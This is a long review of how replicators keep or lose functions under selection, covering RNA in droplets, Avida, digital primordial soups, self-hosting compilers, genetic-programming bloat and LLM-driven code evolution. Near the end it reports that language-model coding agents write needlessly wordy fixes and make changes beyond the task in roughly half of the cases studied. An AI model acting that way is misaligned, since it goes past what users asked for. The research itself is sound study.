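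Each round used about a million droplets and lasted three hours, after which Matsumura and colleagues pooled the RNA and distributed it again. Without droplets, the functional RNA was gone by the fourth round. With droplets but no selection, it had essentially disappeared by the seventh. When they kept only the droplets that glowed, it was still common after nine rounds. They also began one run with 19% functional RNA and 81% parasitic RNA that multiplies 1.46 times as fast. With about 0.6 molecules per droplet and selection for glowing droplets, the functional share rose to 92% by the third round.

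Bansho and colleagues did not need to sort their droplets, because parasites cannot be copied in a droplet without a host. The host RNA carries the gene for the replicase, so a droplet that contains a host can produce more of them. Compartments therefore select automatically for copying machinery when replicators carry the gene for it.

### What the number of molecules per droplet decides

Nghe, with Alex Blokhuis, David Lacoste and Luca Peliti, turned the sorting experiment into a model with two main parameters. One is λ, the average number of molecules that start in a compartment. The other, Λ, is the number of descendants a parasite leaves for each descendant of a functional molecule by the time the enzyme runs short. If m of the n starting molecules are functional, their final share is

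m / (m + (n − m)·Λ).

Most compartments with more than roughly 25% functional RNA pass the selection step, and about 0.67% of those with only parasites pass by mistake. The contents of the selected compartments then mix, and a new round begins.

Nghe and colleagues estimated Λ from RNAs in Matsumura's experiment.

| RNA | Length in nucleotides | Doubling time | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 362 | 25.0 s | 1 |
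| Parasite 1 | 245 | 20.7 s | 13 |
| Parasite 2 | 223 | 17.1 s | 107 |
| Parasite 3 | 129 | 14.6 s | 473 |

The smallest parasite is about a third as long as the functional RNA but doubles only 1.7 times as fast, as the copying-time model would predict when each copy has a large overhead. One molecule must double about 21 times before its copies use up the free enzyme in a droplet, which is enough to turn this modest advantage into a several-hundredfold difference in copy number.

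When Λ is very large, any compartment that receives a parasite ends up almost full of them. Take again a population that is half parasites. With one molecule per compartment, 24% of compartments contain only functional RNA and 39% contain parasites. The next pool is therefore

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.39 × 0.0067) ≈ 99%

functional after a single round. With ten molecules per compartment, only 0.67% of compartments are purely functional, and about the same number full of parasites slip through selection. The functional share stays at 50%, which is almost exactly the tipping point. If it started higher, the functional RNA would take over, and if it started lower, the parasites would.

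For such fast parasites, the model predicts that functional RNA wins from any starting mixture when compartments hold fewer than about 7 molecules each. Between about 7 and 149 molecules, the winner depends on the starting mixture, and above about 149 the parasites always win. These limits do not account for new mutations, which would lower them.

Slower parasites can be harder to eliminate. With ten molecules per compartment and Λ = 5, the model's parasites take over even if they start as one molecule in a thousand. A compartment with a few slow parasites still contains enough functional RNA to pass selection, so it carries the parasites into the next round. In a separate model by Matsumura and colleagues, selection also favored slower parasites. The parasite that took over without selection multiplied 1.60 times as fast as the functional RNA, while the most common one under selection was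 only 1.18 times as fast.

*The generality of transient compartmentalization and its associated error thresholds* (2019) points out that when cell-like compartments divide, the daughters often lose their functional replicators by chance if the compartments' capacity is too small. If the capacity is too large, the daughters are too similar for selection among them to work.

### When the remedy fails

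RNA populations in droplets can still go extinct. In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, Yukawa and colleagues (2026) moved RNA from Ichihashi's long experiment into an automated reactor and ran it for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations. The RNA lost much of its diversity and often went extinct in the later stages. Highly competitive parasites appeared, and hosts that replicated less well became dominant.

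Accounts of the cause differ. The study's abstract gives the main cause as frequent dilution, which left the RNA less time to replicate. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) emphasises the constant stirring, which mixed the contents of droplets more often than the earlier five-hourly transfers did. The reactor changed both conditions, so both may have contributed. Once hosts were scarce, harmful mutations could also have accumulated by chance.

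Most models of temporary compartments assume that all the contents mix completely between rounds, but partial mixing may itself be important. *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) models compartments that keep some of their contents from one round to the next, so a droplet with few parasites can pass some of its advantage on to the droplets that form from it. The paper tests the model against the oscillations of four RNA replicators. It concludes that this "memory" strongly affects how hosts and parasites change together, and that stirring weakens the memory.

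### Parasites that made hosts more elaborate

Spatial structure can have the same effect as droplets, because a replicator on a surface mostly meets its neighbours. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found that strong parasites in a spatial model indirectly favoured hosts with higher replication rates. When copying took longer, the parasites evolved to become worse templates.

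Hosts evolved more complex defences against parasites in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of instructions. When two strings bind, one can run its instructions and copy the other. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) began with a hand-written replicator. Short parasites appeared almost immediately, and the replicators became shorter too. The replicators then evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage, much as a larger overhead would in the copying-time model. They also evolved increasingly complex ways to tell copies of themselves from parasites. New parasites kept arising from mutated replicators, so the hosts remained under pressure.

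RNA genomes can also grow by joining together. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (2023) put two separate RNAs, one encoding the replicase and the other a metabolic enzyme, through repeated rounds of replication, dilution and mixing in droplets. RNAs that carried both genes emerged. Joining plausibly helps because the two genes always end up in the same droplet, which could make up for the longer time needed to copy the joined RNA.

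## Making useful work count towards reproduction

In Ichihashi's droplets, RNA kept its replicase gene because the enzyme mostly copied RNA in the same droplet. A function unrelated to copying can also survive if performing it helps the replicator make more copies. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida around this kind of reward. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they created the platform in 1993 and gave programs bonus processor cycles for computational tasks, such as adding two numbers. A program with more cycles copies itself more often, so the code for addition can spread.

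### What a function has to earn

*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* lists several ways a mutation can slow reproduction in Avida: the program may acquire fewer resources, copy itself less efficiently or have more material to copy. A useful function adds material to copy but also brings in resources.

The earlier break-even condition for a function counted only copying errors, but the extra code also takes time to copy. With overhead t0, copying speed v, length L and error rate R, a function that needs k extra essential symbols and multiplies a replicator's opportunities to copy itself by m pays for itself if

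m·(1 − R)^k > (v·t0 + L + k) / (v·t0 + L).

The left side is the gain after copying errors, and the right side is the factor by which each copy takes longer. Under size-neutral allocation, the right side is close to 1, so only the errors matter.

In Avida, the logical operation AND takes at least nine functional instructions in the right order, according to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. Gupta and colleagues began their runs with a program of 20 instructions. Using these realistic values, the table lists the smallest m at which adding nine instructions to such a program gives it a reproductive advantage, ignoring the overhead and the time needed to run the function.

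| Errors per instruction | Equal processor shares | Size-neutral allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| 0.0075 | 1.55 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

In Gupta's runs, each rewarded function multiplied a program's share of the processor by between 2 and 32. At the lowest mutation rate, a doubling easily outweighs the disadvantage of adding instructions, but at the highest it does so only if the program can reuse instructions it already has. This fits Gupta's finding that populations with high mutation rates had fewer functions and used the same instructions for several of them.

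A function that meets the condition will spread once it exists, but it must first arise, and eight of the nine instructions for AND bring no reward. Spare code helps new functions arise. In the lines of descent that Gupta and colleagues traced, 87% of new functions had an insertion within the previous 20 ancestors, while only 60% had a deletion. Typically, the genome grew first, and point mutations then turned the extra code into a rewarded function.

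If the reward disappears, m falls to 1 and the condition fails for every k above zero.

### Three pressures on a genome

Ofria and colleagues describe reproduction as sending a message from parent to offspring, and assume that selection favours genomes whose information gets through fastest and most reliably. This leads to three selection pressures. Compression selection favours shorter messages. Transmission selection favours information that helps a program win more resources, because a program with more resources can send its message more often. Neutrality selection favours encodings that copying errors are less likely to spoil.

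They tested these pressures in seven sets of 100 runs, each with up to 3,600 programs.

| Operations rewarded | Processor time | Genome length | Errors per instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; programs came from a complex world | Equal shares | Free | 0.75% | Genomes shrank and copying became faster |
| None | Size-neutral | Free | 0.75% | No functions beyond copying |
| 10 | Size-neutral | Free | 0.75% | Longer genomes than with no rewards |
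| 78 | Size-neutral | Free | 0.75% | The longest genomes |
| Complex world, three sets | Size-neutral | Fixed at 100 | 0.5%, 1.0% or 1.5% | More harmless mutations at higher error rates |

The shrinking in the first set is the closest Avida counterpart to Spiegelman's experiment. The programs started with code for calculations that were no longer rewarded, and selection removed it. But the new environment also gave every program an equal share of processor time. If the programs had evolved under size-neutral allocation, as in the other sets, then the code became useless at the same time as its length began to slow replication. None of the seven sets moved evolved programs into an environment that removed the rewards but kept size-neutral allocation. The calculations would presumably have decayed there too, since selection no longer protected them, but the genomes might have stayed long.

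The next three sets started from a simple 20-instruction ancestor. As programs acquired rewarded operations, they took longer to copy themselves, but their share of processor time grew more than enough to compensate. When 10 operations were rewarded, different runs evolved different combinations of them.

Neutrality selection works because copying errors multiply a program's effective growth rate by e^(−R·L·(1−ν)), where ν is the fraction of mutations that do no harm. If ν rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in a genome of 100 instructions, the effective growth rate rises by 5% at an error rate of 0.5% and by 16% at an error rate of 1.5%. The pressure to tolerate errors therefore increases with the error rate, and in the experiments ν was higher at higher error rates. However, ν declined slowly in all three sets, because every new function made some positions essential where mutations had been harmless.

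*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes earlier Avida experiments on an effect called "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, populations that copied themselves more slowly but tolerated mutations better tended to outcompete faster, more fragile ones.

Longer genomes alone would be weak evidence of more function, as the junk-filled programs in Tierra showed. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* therefore measures information in genomes fixed at 100 instructions. A position where only one instruction works counts as 1, a position where any instruction works counts as 0, and the rest fall in between on a logarithmic scale. In one transition lasting about 200 generations, the total across positions rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions as a new piece of code spread. Other ways of counting gave increases from 3.0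 to 6.4. The paper argues that this total cannot fall in a large asexual population while length and environment stay fixed, because selection removes mutations that destroy useful information.

The environment has to stay fixed because the information in a genome is about that environment. The paper's example is *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease. Its genome holds somewhat less than a million base pairs of information in a host's airways, but almost none in most other places, because the bacterium can't live there. When the environment changes, genes that no longer carry information about it disappear.

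### Complexity that the experimenter paid for

An obvious objection is that these programs grew because the experimenters rewarded growth. Ofria and colleagues themselves describe a world whose complexity is "determined by the experimenter". With 78 rewarded operations on the list, longer genomes reflect how many rewards the programs collected, rather than a tendency of replication to produce complexity on its own. In the size-neutral world without rewards, the programs developed no functions beyond copying.

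The rewards were also large. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* calls extra computing time the primary way to replicate faster in Avida, and the multipliers of 2 to 32 in Gupta's runs are mostly far above the break-even values in the table. The rewards did not run out either, because one program's success did not reduce the reward available to others. In nature, a food source usually shrinks when more organisms eat it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a weak or exhaustible reward would preserve a function.

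Some of this objection applies to living things as well, since no organism chooses how much energy the sugar it digests will provide. Ofria and colleagues compare rewarded calculations to genes for enzymes that release energy from chemical reactions. An experimenter can choose to reward AND, but the code that computes it still has to evolve. The objection therefore does not undermine the conclusion that selection keeps rewarded functions. However, Avida is not evidence that functions will appear, or last, when nothing in the environment rewards them.

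Besides supplying the rewards, Avida's designers wrote the first self-copier and built a copy instruction into the language. Extra processor time makes that instruction run more often. More recent experiments remove some of this help.

### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 random 64-byte programs written in BFF, an extended version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In each round, the system joined random pairs end to end, ran each pair as one program and cut it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. Nothing rewarded copying or any other behaviour, yet self-copying programs came to dominate 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

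Few of these takeovers came from replicators that were in the starting mixture by chance. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had been taken over after 128 epochs, whereas adding one hand-written replicator led to takeovers in 22% of runs in that time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised that conclusion in *BFF*. The earlier work had detected replicators only once they filled the soup, whereas the new study tested whether individual programs could copy themselves. The first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs in the interacting soup and 29 million when every byte was uniformly random. When half the random bytes were instructions, it took 450,000. Random search can therefore find replicators faster than interaction does if the mixture of symbols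 is favourable. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because a program that never meets another has nowhere to write its copy.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also built a soup of 16-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. The first replicators usually copied themselves by pushing bytes onto the stack, an area of memory for temporary storage. More robust replicators, which used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later displaced them. The same change occurred in the next experiment, where it determined whether programs had room for anything besides copying.

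### Copiers that filled the whole tape

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the Z80 programs polynomials to calculate. Their soup held 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 grids called niches, each with its own polynomial, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so for the harder polynomials a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

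Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three different inputs drawn from 0 to 15. A program that gave any wrong answer interacted with probability 0.3. One that gave three right answers interacted with probability

1 − 0.3·k/512,

where k is the average number of steps it ran for, up to a limit of 512. Passing therefore earned a program between 2.3 and 3.3 times as many chances to interact, with the most going to programs that stopped early. During an interaction the two programs ran as one, as in the earlier soups. The reward brought only opportunities, and a program had to use them to copy itself.

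The first replicators to dominate were long chains of paired load and push instructions that filled the whole 32-byte tape, with each pair copying two bytes. As these replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could calculate but could not copy themselves and so gained nothing from three times as many interactions.

Every program had 32 bytes before and after this takeover, so the population lost functions without any genome getting shorter. Calculation and copying needed the same limited space, and copying displaced calculation because no program could persist without copying. Every program also had the same 512 steps for an interaction, so speed did not explain the loss.

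Later, replicators based on the block-copy instruction took over. These can work with only four bytes, leaving the other 28 free. As these compact replicators spread, the number of solved tasks recovered and then rose above its earlier level. In one evolved program for n + 1, six bytes do the copying and three do the calculation.

Cicala and colleagues ran the soup without tasks to see whether the rewards had caused the change. Compact replicators still took over, but more slowly. Errors in their 28 free bytes do not stop them from copying, so they tolerate mutations better, and this alone favours them. Every program in the runs without tasks interacted with probability 1, so it had at least as many chances to copy itself as a program that faced a test. A shortage of interactions therefore cannot explain the slower change.

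The rewards made a larger difference when Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copy instruction and two of its relatives. Replicators then had to build an explicit loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time, which takes 11 bytes in the standard version. These replicators consistently took over when calculation tasks were rewarded, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

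### What copying costs the calculation

Carrying copying machinery was still a disadvantage. In a control experiment, the system copied programs automatically and exactly, so programs could use all 32 bytes for the task. Cicala and colleagues ran each version 2,000 times.

| Tasks | Programs that copied themselves | Built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear polynomials | Solved in most runs | Solved in most runs |
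| 10 quadratic polynomials | About 50–60% of runs | More than 96% on average |
| 4 cubic polynomials | 4–7% of runs | 21–31% of runs |

Built-in copying both freed space and eliminated copying errors, so the control does not show which mattered more. Anyone who only wants programs that solve the task does better by building in the copying. With evolved copying, programs reached the same solutions by a wider range of routes, but this variety did not help them solve more tasks.

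Rewarding a difficult function also failed to produce it when programs could not reach it through easier ones. Code could normally move between niches because about one partner in 20 came from anywhere in the soup. When Cicala and colleagues isolated the niches completely, the programs solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. They also tested tasks singly, giving each the entire population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in one niche, but the programs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Rewarding nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

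With the niches connected, solutions to easier tasks served as starting points for solving harder ones. A larger soup with 64 niches produced a 32-byte program that copies itself and calculates n⁶ + n² + n (modulo 256, since the output has only eight bits).

### Only what the test measures

Selection preserves a function only as far as performing it affects reproduction. Cicala's programs receive inputs from 0 to 15, so a mutation that spoils only their answers for inputs such as 16 or 200 is neutral, because it doesn't affect how often they reproduce.

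Selection is also weaker where the test often misses an error. A program that is wrong for just one of the 16 inputs passes if the three test inputs avoid it, which happens in

455/560 ≈ 81%

of tests. Ignoring the penalty for running time, a fully correct program gets about 15% more interactions than this flawed one. That is a strong enough advantage to favour the correct program, but it is much smaller than the 233% advantage over a program that always fails.

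Under the running-time penalty, which applied only during the test, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs also behaved differently during tests and interactions. They relied on a processor register called D, which held the input during a test and always started at zero during an interaction. The input was nonzero 15 times out of 16. These programs stopped early when D was nonzero and ran on when it was zero.

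A few programs skipped copying during the test in a similar way. In one that calculates n², the processor normally reads the two bytes of the block-copy instruction as part of an address, so it doesn't execute them. When D is zero, the program jumps back to a slightly different starting point, and the processor executes the same two bytes as the copy instruction. Cicala and colleagues report savings of 32 to 46 steps per test. By their formula, saving 46 steps is equivalent to about 2.7 percentage points of interaction probability.

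These programs still had to calculate the right answer, but they skipped copying when it would have used steps without producing a lasting copy. Conditional stopping became more common as the penalty rose, although the correlation across 800 runs was weak (0.21). Still, the result shows that a penalty applied only during testing can select for behaviour that occurs only during testing, provided that something in the program's surroundings differs between the phases. Putting random values in register D during interactions would have removed one such difference, but the program could still have used the memory next to it, which was blank during tests and held a partner during interactions.

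### Whether lost functions can return

Functions can return when rewards are available. In Cicala's soup, task solving recovered after compact replicators freed up space. In Avida, short genomes grew and gained functions when Gupta and colleagues lowered the mutation rate.

In both cases the rewards were present from the start. It is harder to say what happens to replicators that first adapt only to fast copying. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* comes closest to testing this. LaBar, Hintze and Adami searched a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions and found 75 that could replicate at that fixed length. They let the descendants of each evolve for 1,000 generations under selection for copying speed alone. Then they took the fittest descendant, began rewarding nine logical operations, and let ten populations evolve for another 10,000 generations. For comparison,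 they gave the original replicators the same rewards without the speed-selection stage.

All but one of the replicators fell into two groups, which the paper calls hc and fg after instruction sequences they contain.

| Group | Evolved a function without prior selection for speed | Evolved a function after selection for speed |
|---|---|---|
| hc | 26 of 62 | 7 of 62 |
| fg | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

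The difference comes from how the two groups copy themselves. Before copying, a program has to set the position where the daughter's code will begin. The hc programs do this in a few steps, whereas the fg programs run through their copying loop about 15 times first. If the loop has n instructions, c of which copy, the fittest hc programs need about

15 − n + 15n/c

steps per copy, and fg programs need 15n more. Take a loop of six instructions and raise the number that copy from one to three. An hc program goes from 99 steps to 39 and becomes 2.5 times as fast. An fg program goes from 189 to 129, which makes it only about 1.5 times as fast.

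Better copying therefore benefits hc programs more than fg programs, and hc programs accumulate more mutations that improve it. These mutations occupy positions that might otherwise have become part of a calculation, and changing those positions again would slow the program down. In fg programs, more of the genome stays neutral, and the neutral part can drift until it happens to contain something useful.

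None of these replicators had shrunk or lost a function, so the experiment shows that adapting for speed can make new functions harder to evolve, but not that lost ones cannot return. The fixed length probably also matters a great deal. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, programs could gain and lose instructions, and all 58 random replicators of length 15 evolved at least one rewarded function in at least one of ten runs. The hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst, evolving functions in only one of ten runs. But that study also used populations of 10,000 instead of 3,600, so the freedom to grow may not explain the whole difference.

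LaBar, Hintze and Adami suggest that lack of space could have trapped Spiegelman's RNA in a similar way, because a genome cut down for speed may be too short to hold genes for new functions. They note that the RNA experiment does not prove this. The shortage of space need not be permanent, because RNA can grow again, as the smallest RNAs copied by Qβ replicase did. But extra length slows copying immediately, and a new function brings no benefit until it works.

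## When added code speeds up copying, and when code grows for free

Code for a rewarded task makes up for its length by bringing the program more processor time. Added code can also make up for its length by speeding up the copying itself. The computer scientist Lance Williams argued in *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers* (2013) that programs that only copy themselves have very little room for this. A good copier of this kind takes time proportional to its length and is easy to write or evolve. Once it exists, a shorter version is always faster, so selection for speed can do little except shrink it.

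In Tierra, a 24-instruction program with unrolled loops copied itself faster than its 23-instruction rivals, so shorter programs are not always faster. But unrolling loops soon stops bringing further gains, and Williams wanted a replicator with more room for improvement.

His replicator carries its own source code, written in a small high-level language, as its genome. It reproduces by compiling this code, or translating it into the machine code that the daughter will run. Since the program is itself a compiler, a change that makes it produce faster machine code also makes its descendants compile faster.

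### What an addition has to save

Suppose a replicator has L symbols and does an amount of work c on each of them to reproduce. An addition of k symbols cuts the work per symbol by a fraction s, after allowing for the work of running the new code. Ignoring fixed overhead, reproduction gets faster if

(L + k)·c·(1 − s) < L·c,

which simplifies to

s > k / (L + k).

Added code speeds up copying only if the fraction of work it saves, s, exceeds its share of the enlarged genome. Code that does nothing for copying has s = 0, so it never meets this condition. Doubling the copying loop of a 23-instruction Tierra program saves 25% of the loop's work, which is more than the 8% threshold if the change adds two instructions.

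A compiler does far more with each symbol than a plain copier does. It has to work out what kind of expression it is reading, choose machine instructions for it and keep track of the context, so there are many more places to save work. Added code is also easier to justify in a longer program. Two extra symbols have to save 8% of the work in a program of 23 symbols, but only 0.2% in one of 1,000. A replicator that has already shrunk therefore needs a larger improvement to justify the same addition.

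### A compiler that evolved a shortcut

The improvement in Williams's experiment affects how one function calls another. The machine normally saves its place before the call and restores it afterwards. If the call is the last thing the first function does, this is unnecessary, because the machine leaves that place as soon as it restores it. Compilers that recognise such "tail calls" omit the saving and restoring. Williams's ancestor did not omit them. Its code had two places where a test for tail calls could go, one for functions with one argument and one for functions with two.

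The table gives the leanest version of each type. A non-trivial test is a branch point where both outcomes occur during reproduction. A "return" restores the machine's place after a call, and Williams used the number of returns as a proxy for how much work reproduction takes.

| Type | Tail calls recognised | Non-trivial tests | Returns per reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ancestor) | None | 8 | 551 |
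| B | One kind | 9 | 333 |
| C | The other kind | 9 | 432 |
| D | Both kinds | 10 | 183 |

Type D, the most complex, needs only a third as many returns as the ancestor. These totals include the returns used to compile the added tests, so the additions clearly speed up copying by this measure. The gain in actual running time may be smaller, because recognising tail calls eliminates returns, and returns are the only operation the measure counts.

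Each improvement takes two mutations. The first replaces a piece of code with a test whose two branches both contain that code. This never breaks the compiler, but it adds code to process and saves nothing. The second simplifies one of the branches, which usually breaks the compiler but very occasionally removes the unnecessary saving and restoring. Under constant selection for efficiency, a program with only the first mutation is at a disadvantage and will probably disappear before the second occurs.

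Williams got around this by changing the definition of fitness every ten generations. Programs scored higher for having more non-trivial tests in the first ten generations, for having fewer returns in the next ten, and so on for 100 generations. All 200 programs in the population were type A at the start. An outside procedure picked parents through tournaments among four randomly chosen programs and combined the code of two winners, so the compilers never raced each other directly.

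Type D evolved in 81 of 100 runs, after a median of 29 generations, and took over the population in 70 runs. In about a third of the successful runs, types B and C arose in separate lines of descent and a cross between them produced type D. New types usually appeared during periods that rewarded complexity and took over during periods that rewarded efficiency.

The experiment therefore shows that selection for efficient copying can keep added code, but not that it can produce such code unaided. The first steps made copying less efficient, and periods with a different reward helped the population get past these steps. Williams reports no runs under constant selection for efficiency, so it is unclear how often a population would have done so without help. He shares the objection that Avida's designers rewarded its programs for complexity, yet his own programs received a similar reward half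 the time. Any code they kept through the other half, however, had to be worth the resources it used.

Extra material can speed up reproduction in another way, by letting more of the work happen at once. Williams, in *Increased Complexity and Fitness of Artificial Cells* (2021), starts from the observation that larger bacterial cells replicate in less time than smaller ones, although they have more to build. They manage this with tens of thousands of ribosomes, the machines that make protein, working in parallel. If m machines share an amount of work W equally, building one more at a cost of w pays when

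(W + w)/(m + 1) < W/m, or w < W/m.

Another machine is worth building as long as building it takes less work than each existing machine already does. Adding machines makes the cell larger but doesn't necessarily lengthen its genome, since one gene can be used to build many ribosome parts.

### Where length costs almost nothing

Genetic programming evolves programs to solve a given problem. An outside procedure scores each program, chooses the better ones as parents and writes out their children. It copies a long program almost as easily as a short one, and each child gets one place in the next generation whatever its length. Copying time therefore has no effect on fitness, and compression selection disappears.

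Programs in these systems usually grow, often long after their scores have stopped improving. Some growth is useful, because runs tend to start from small random programs that can't yet solve the problem. Growth without a matching gain in score is called bloat.

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let bloat run much further than usual. His programs were trees built from four logical operations, and they had to compute a function of six yes-or-no inputs. A program's score was the number of the 64 possible input combinations it got right. In a typical run with 500 programs, every program had a perfect score by generation 312. The trees kept growing anyway, until one reached the limit of a million nodes after 5,355 generations. In a tree from generation 400, 111 of the 15,495 instructions affected the output.

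### Why programs bloat

The oldest explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Langdon's programs changed only through crossover, which replaces a randomly chosen branch of one tree with a branch from another. Each child undergoes one such replacement, however large the tree is. If K of a tree's N nodes matter, the replacement hits one of them with probability

K/N,

which is about 0.7% for the tree with 111 useful instructions. More padding makes a damaging hit less likely.

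Padding gives RNA no such protection, because each symbol has its own chance of being miscopied. Padding is therefore a burden when errors occur per symbol and copying takes time, but an advantage when damage occurs once per copy and extra length doesn't slow copying.

Langdon's data support this explanation. A child inherits the root of its tree, and usually most of its code, from one parent. Of the children that scored worse than their parents, 90% had inherited the root from a parent of below-average size. Selection removed these children, which left the larger trees to reproduce. Much of the larger trees' protection came from branches whose output had become constant, so changes further down made no difference.

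The explanation also predicts where growth should stop. In a population of M programs, crossover hits useful code about M·K/N times per generation. Once N is larger than

M·K,

this happens less than once per generation, and selection has almost nothing left to remove. With 500 programs and an average of 497 useful nodes, the limit is about 250,000 nodes. Langdon tested the idea in ten runs of up to 100,000 generations with only 50 programs, for which he expected a limit near 25,000. The median of the average tree size was 42,507. That is fairly close for such a rough estimate, but sizes fluctuated enormously, and the largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes.

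Another explanation is that useless code tends to sit in small branches near the tips of a tree. A child that loses one of these branches in crossover and gains one of average size works as well as its parent and is larger. Children that lose useful code have often lost a bigger branch, and selection removes them. This fits Langdon's typical run, in which 51% of the 6,695 failed children were smaller than the parent that supplied the root and 30% were larger. But those parents were already smaller than average by much more than the change in size, so this effect seems to be secondary.

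Crossover may also promote growth through the sizes it produces. It leaves the average size unchanged, because what one tree loses another gains, but repeated crossover creates many very small programs and a few large ones. Very small programs rarely solve anything, so selection discards them and the average rises. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes Dignum and Poli's model of this process, which predicts bloat whenever reasonably good programs need some minimum size. The sizes in Langdon's runs resembled the distribution that theory predicts for crossover alone, but differed from it significantly. He attributes the difference to the little selection that remained.

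Finally, many more long programs than short ones do the same job, so a search that ignores length will tend to find long ones. This can't be sufficient by itself, because when Langdon switched selection off, the average size wandered up and down instead of climbing. Bloat in his system needed selection, even though he wasn't selecting for length.

### Penalties on length

The usual cure is to make length cost something again. If a program x has score f(x) and length ℓ(x), the experimenter selects on

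f(x) − c·ℓ(x),

where c is a chosen penalty per symbol. An addition of k symbols now pays only if it raises the score by more than c·k. The penalty does the job that copying time does for RNA, and it can go wrong in the same way. If c is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the population converges on tiny programs that solve nothing.

A good value of c depends on the problem and changes during a run. One method recalculates it every generation. When crossover leaves the average length unchanged and a program's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score, the average grows in proportion to the covariance between length and score. Setting that covariance to zero for the penalised score gives

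Cov(ℓ, f − c·ℓ) = 0, so c = Cov(ℓ, f)/Var(ℓ).

With this penalty, the average length should stay roughly where it is, apart from chance.

A gentler rule uses length only to break ties between programs with equal scores. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analysed a simple algorithm on two simple problems and proved that preferring smaller trees prunes redundant code efficiently. Even without this preference, the trees grew only by a factor that rises slowly with problem size. This result doesn't conflict with Langdon's enormous trees, because the algorithm uses mutation without crossover, and crossover is central to most explanations for bloat.

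Williams's compilers avoided bloat partly for a related reason. During the periods when selection favoured efficiency, it strongly disfavoured added code that had not made copying more efficient.

### Code evolved by language models

In many recent systems, a language model mutates the programs. It receives one or more programs, usually with their scores, and writes a new version, which a separate procedure tests. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, programs grew or stayed about the same length when selection depended only on task performance.

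Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, tracked programs that language models evolved for three kinds of optimisation problem. The number of tokens (the words and symbols of the code) tended to rise over a run, most clearly with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better at general optimisation and at packing items into bins, but worse at finding short routes through a set of cities. Some of the growth was therefore probably useful, although a correlation can't show whether the added code improved programs or merely accumulated in good ones.

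In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that choose parents in another evolutionary system. Without length control, the average program grew over the generations, while the best score could stagnate. They describe this as the language-model counterpart of bloat in genetic programming.

Programs grew less in the largest of these data sets. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four evolutionary systems and five language models. On mathematical tasks, the best program at the end had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program, compared with about 1.0 times on programming-contest problems. The contest runs began with programs that were already large, which may explain the difference better than the type of task does.

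The programs kept gaining and losing lines even while their length stayed stable. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five iterations before. Some of the later changes on the mathematical tasks also seem to have been unnecessary. When Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through the runs and tuned only their numerical constants, 13 matched or beat the final best score. They did not test whether the finished programs could have been shorter.

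Code written by a language model may grow for a different reason than code in genetic programming. Crossover between trees doesn't change the average length, so growth in genetic programming has to come from selection. A language model may write longer code even without selection. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined fixes that language models wrote for existing software, outside any evolutionary system, and found that their size was rising. Two models were used to judge the successful fixes that were longer than the human version. Their ratings attributed the extra length to needlessly wordy code in around 60% of cases and to changes beyond the task in 50–65%.

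Training could contribute to this habit. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews evidence that some common training methods reward longer responses, but notes that nobody had directly studied how this affects code quality. It also describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code became more verbose in most cases. Instructions to write good code made the first versions less verbose but did not slow the increase.

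The remedies resemble those from genetic programming, except that the experimenter can also ask the model for shorter code. Zhang and colleagues put a limit of 30 lines in the prompt. Models don't always stay within the limit, so the researchers also selected on length. They penalized a program for every other program that scored at least as well and was the same length or shorter, and the penalty was larger if the two were similar. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) steers mutation by asking the model to increase or decrease a chosen feature of the code.

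*Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) adds a separate clean-up step where the model merges duplicated branches and removes dead code. The system accepts the new version only if its performance is within a small margin of the old version's. Unlike a length penalty, this limits how much performance can be lost in exchange for shorter code, but it relies on the model to do the shortening.

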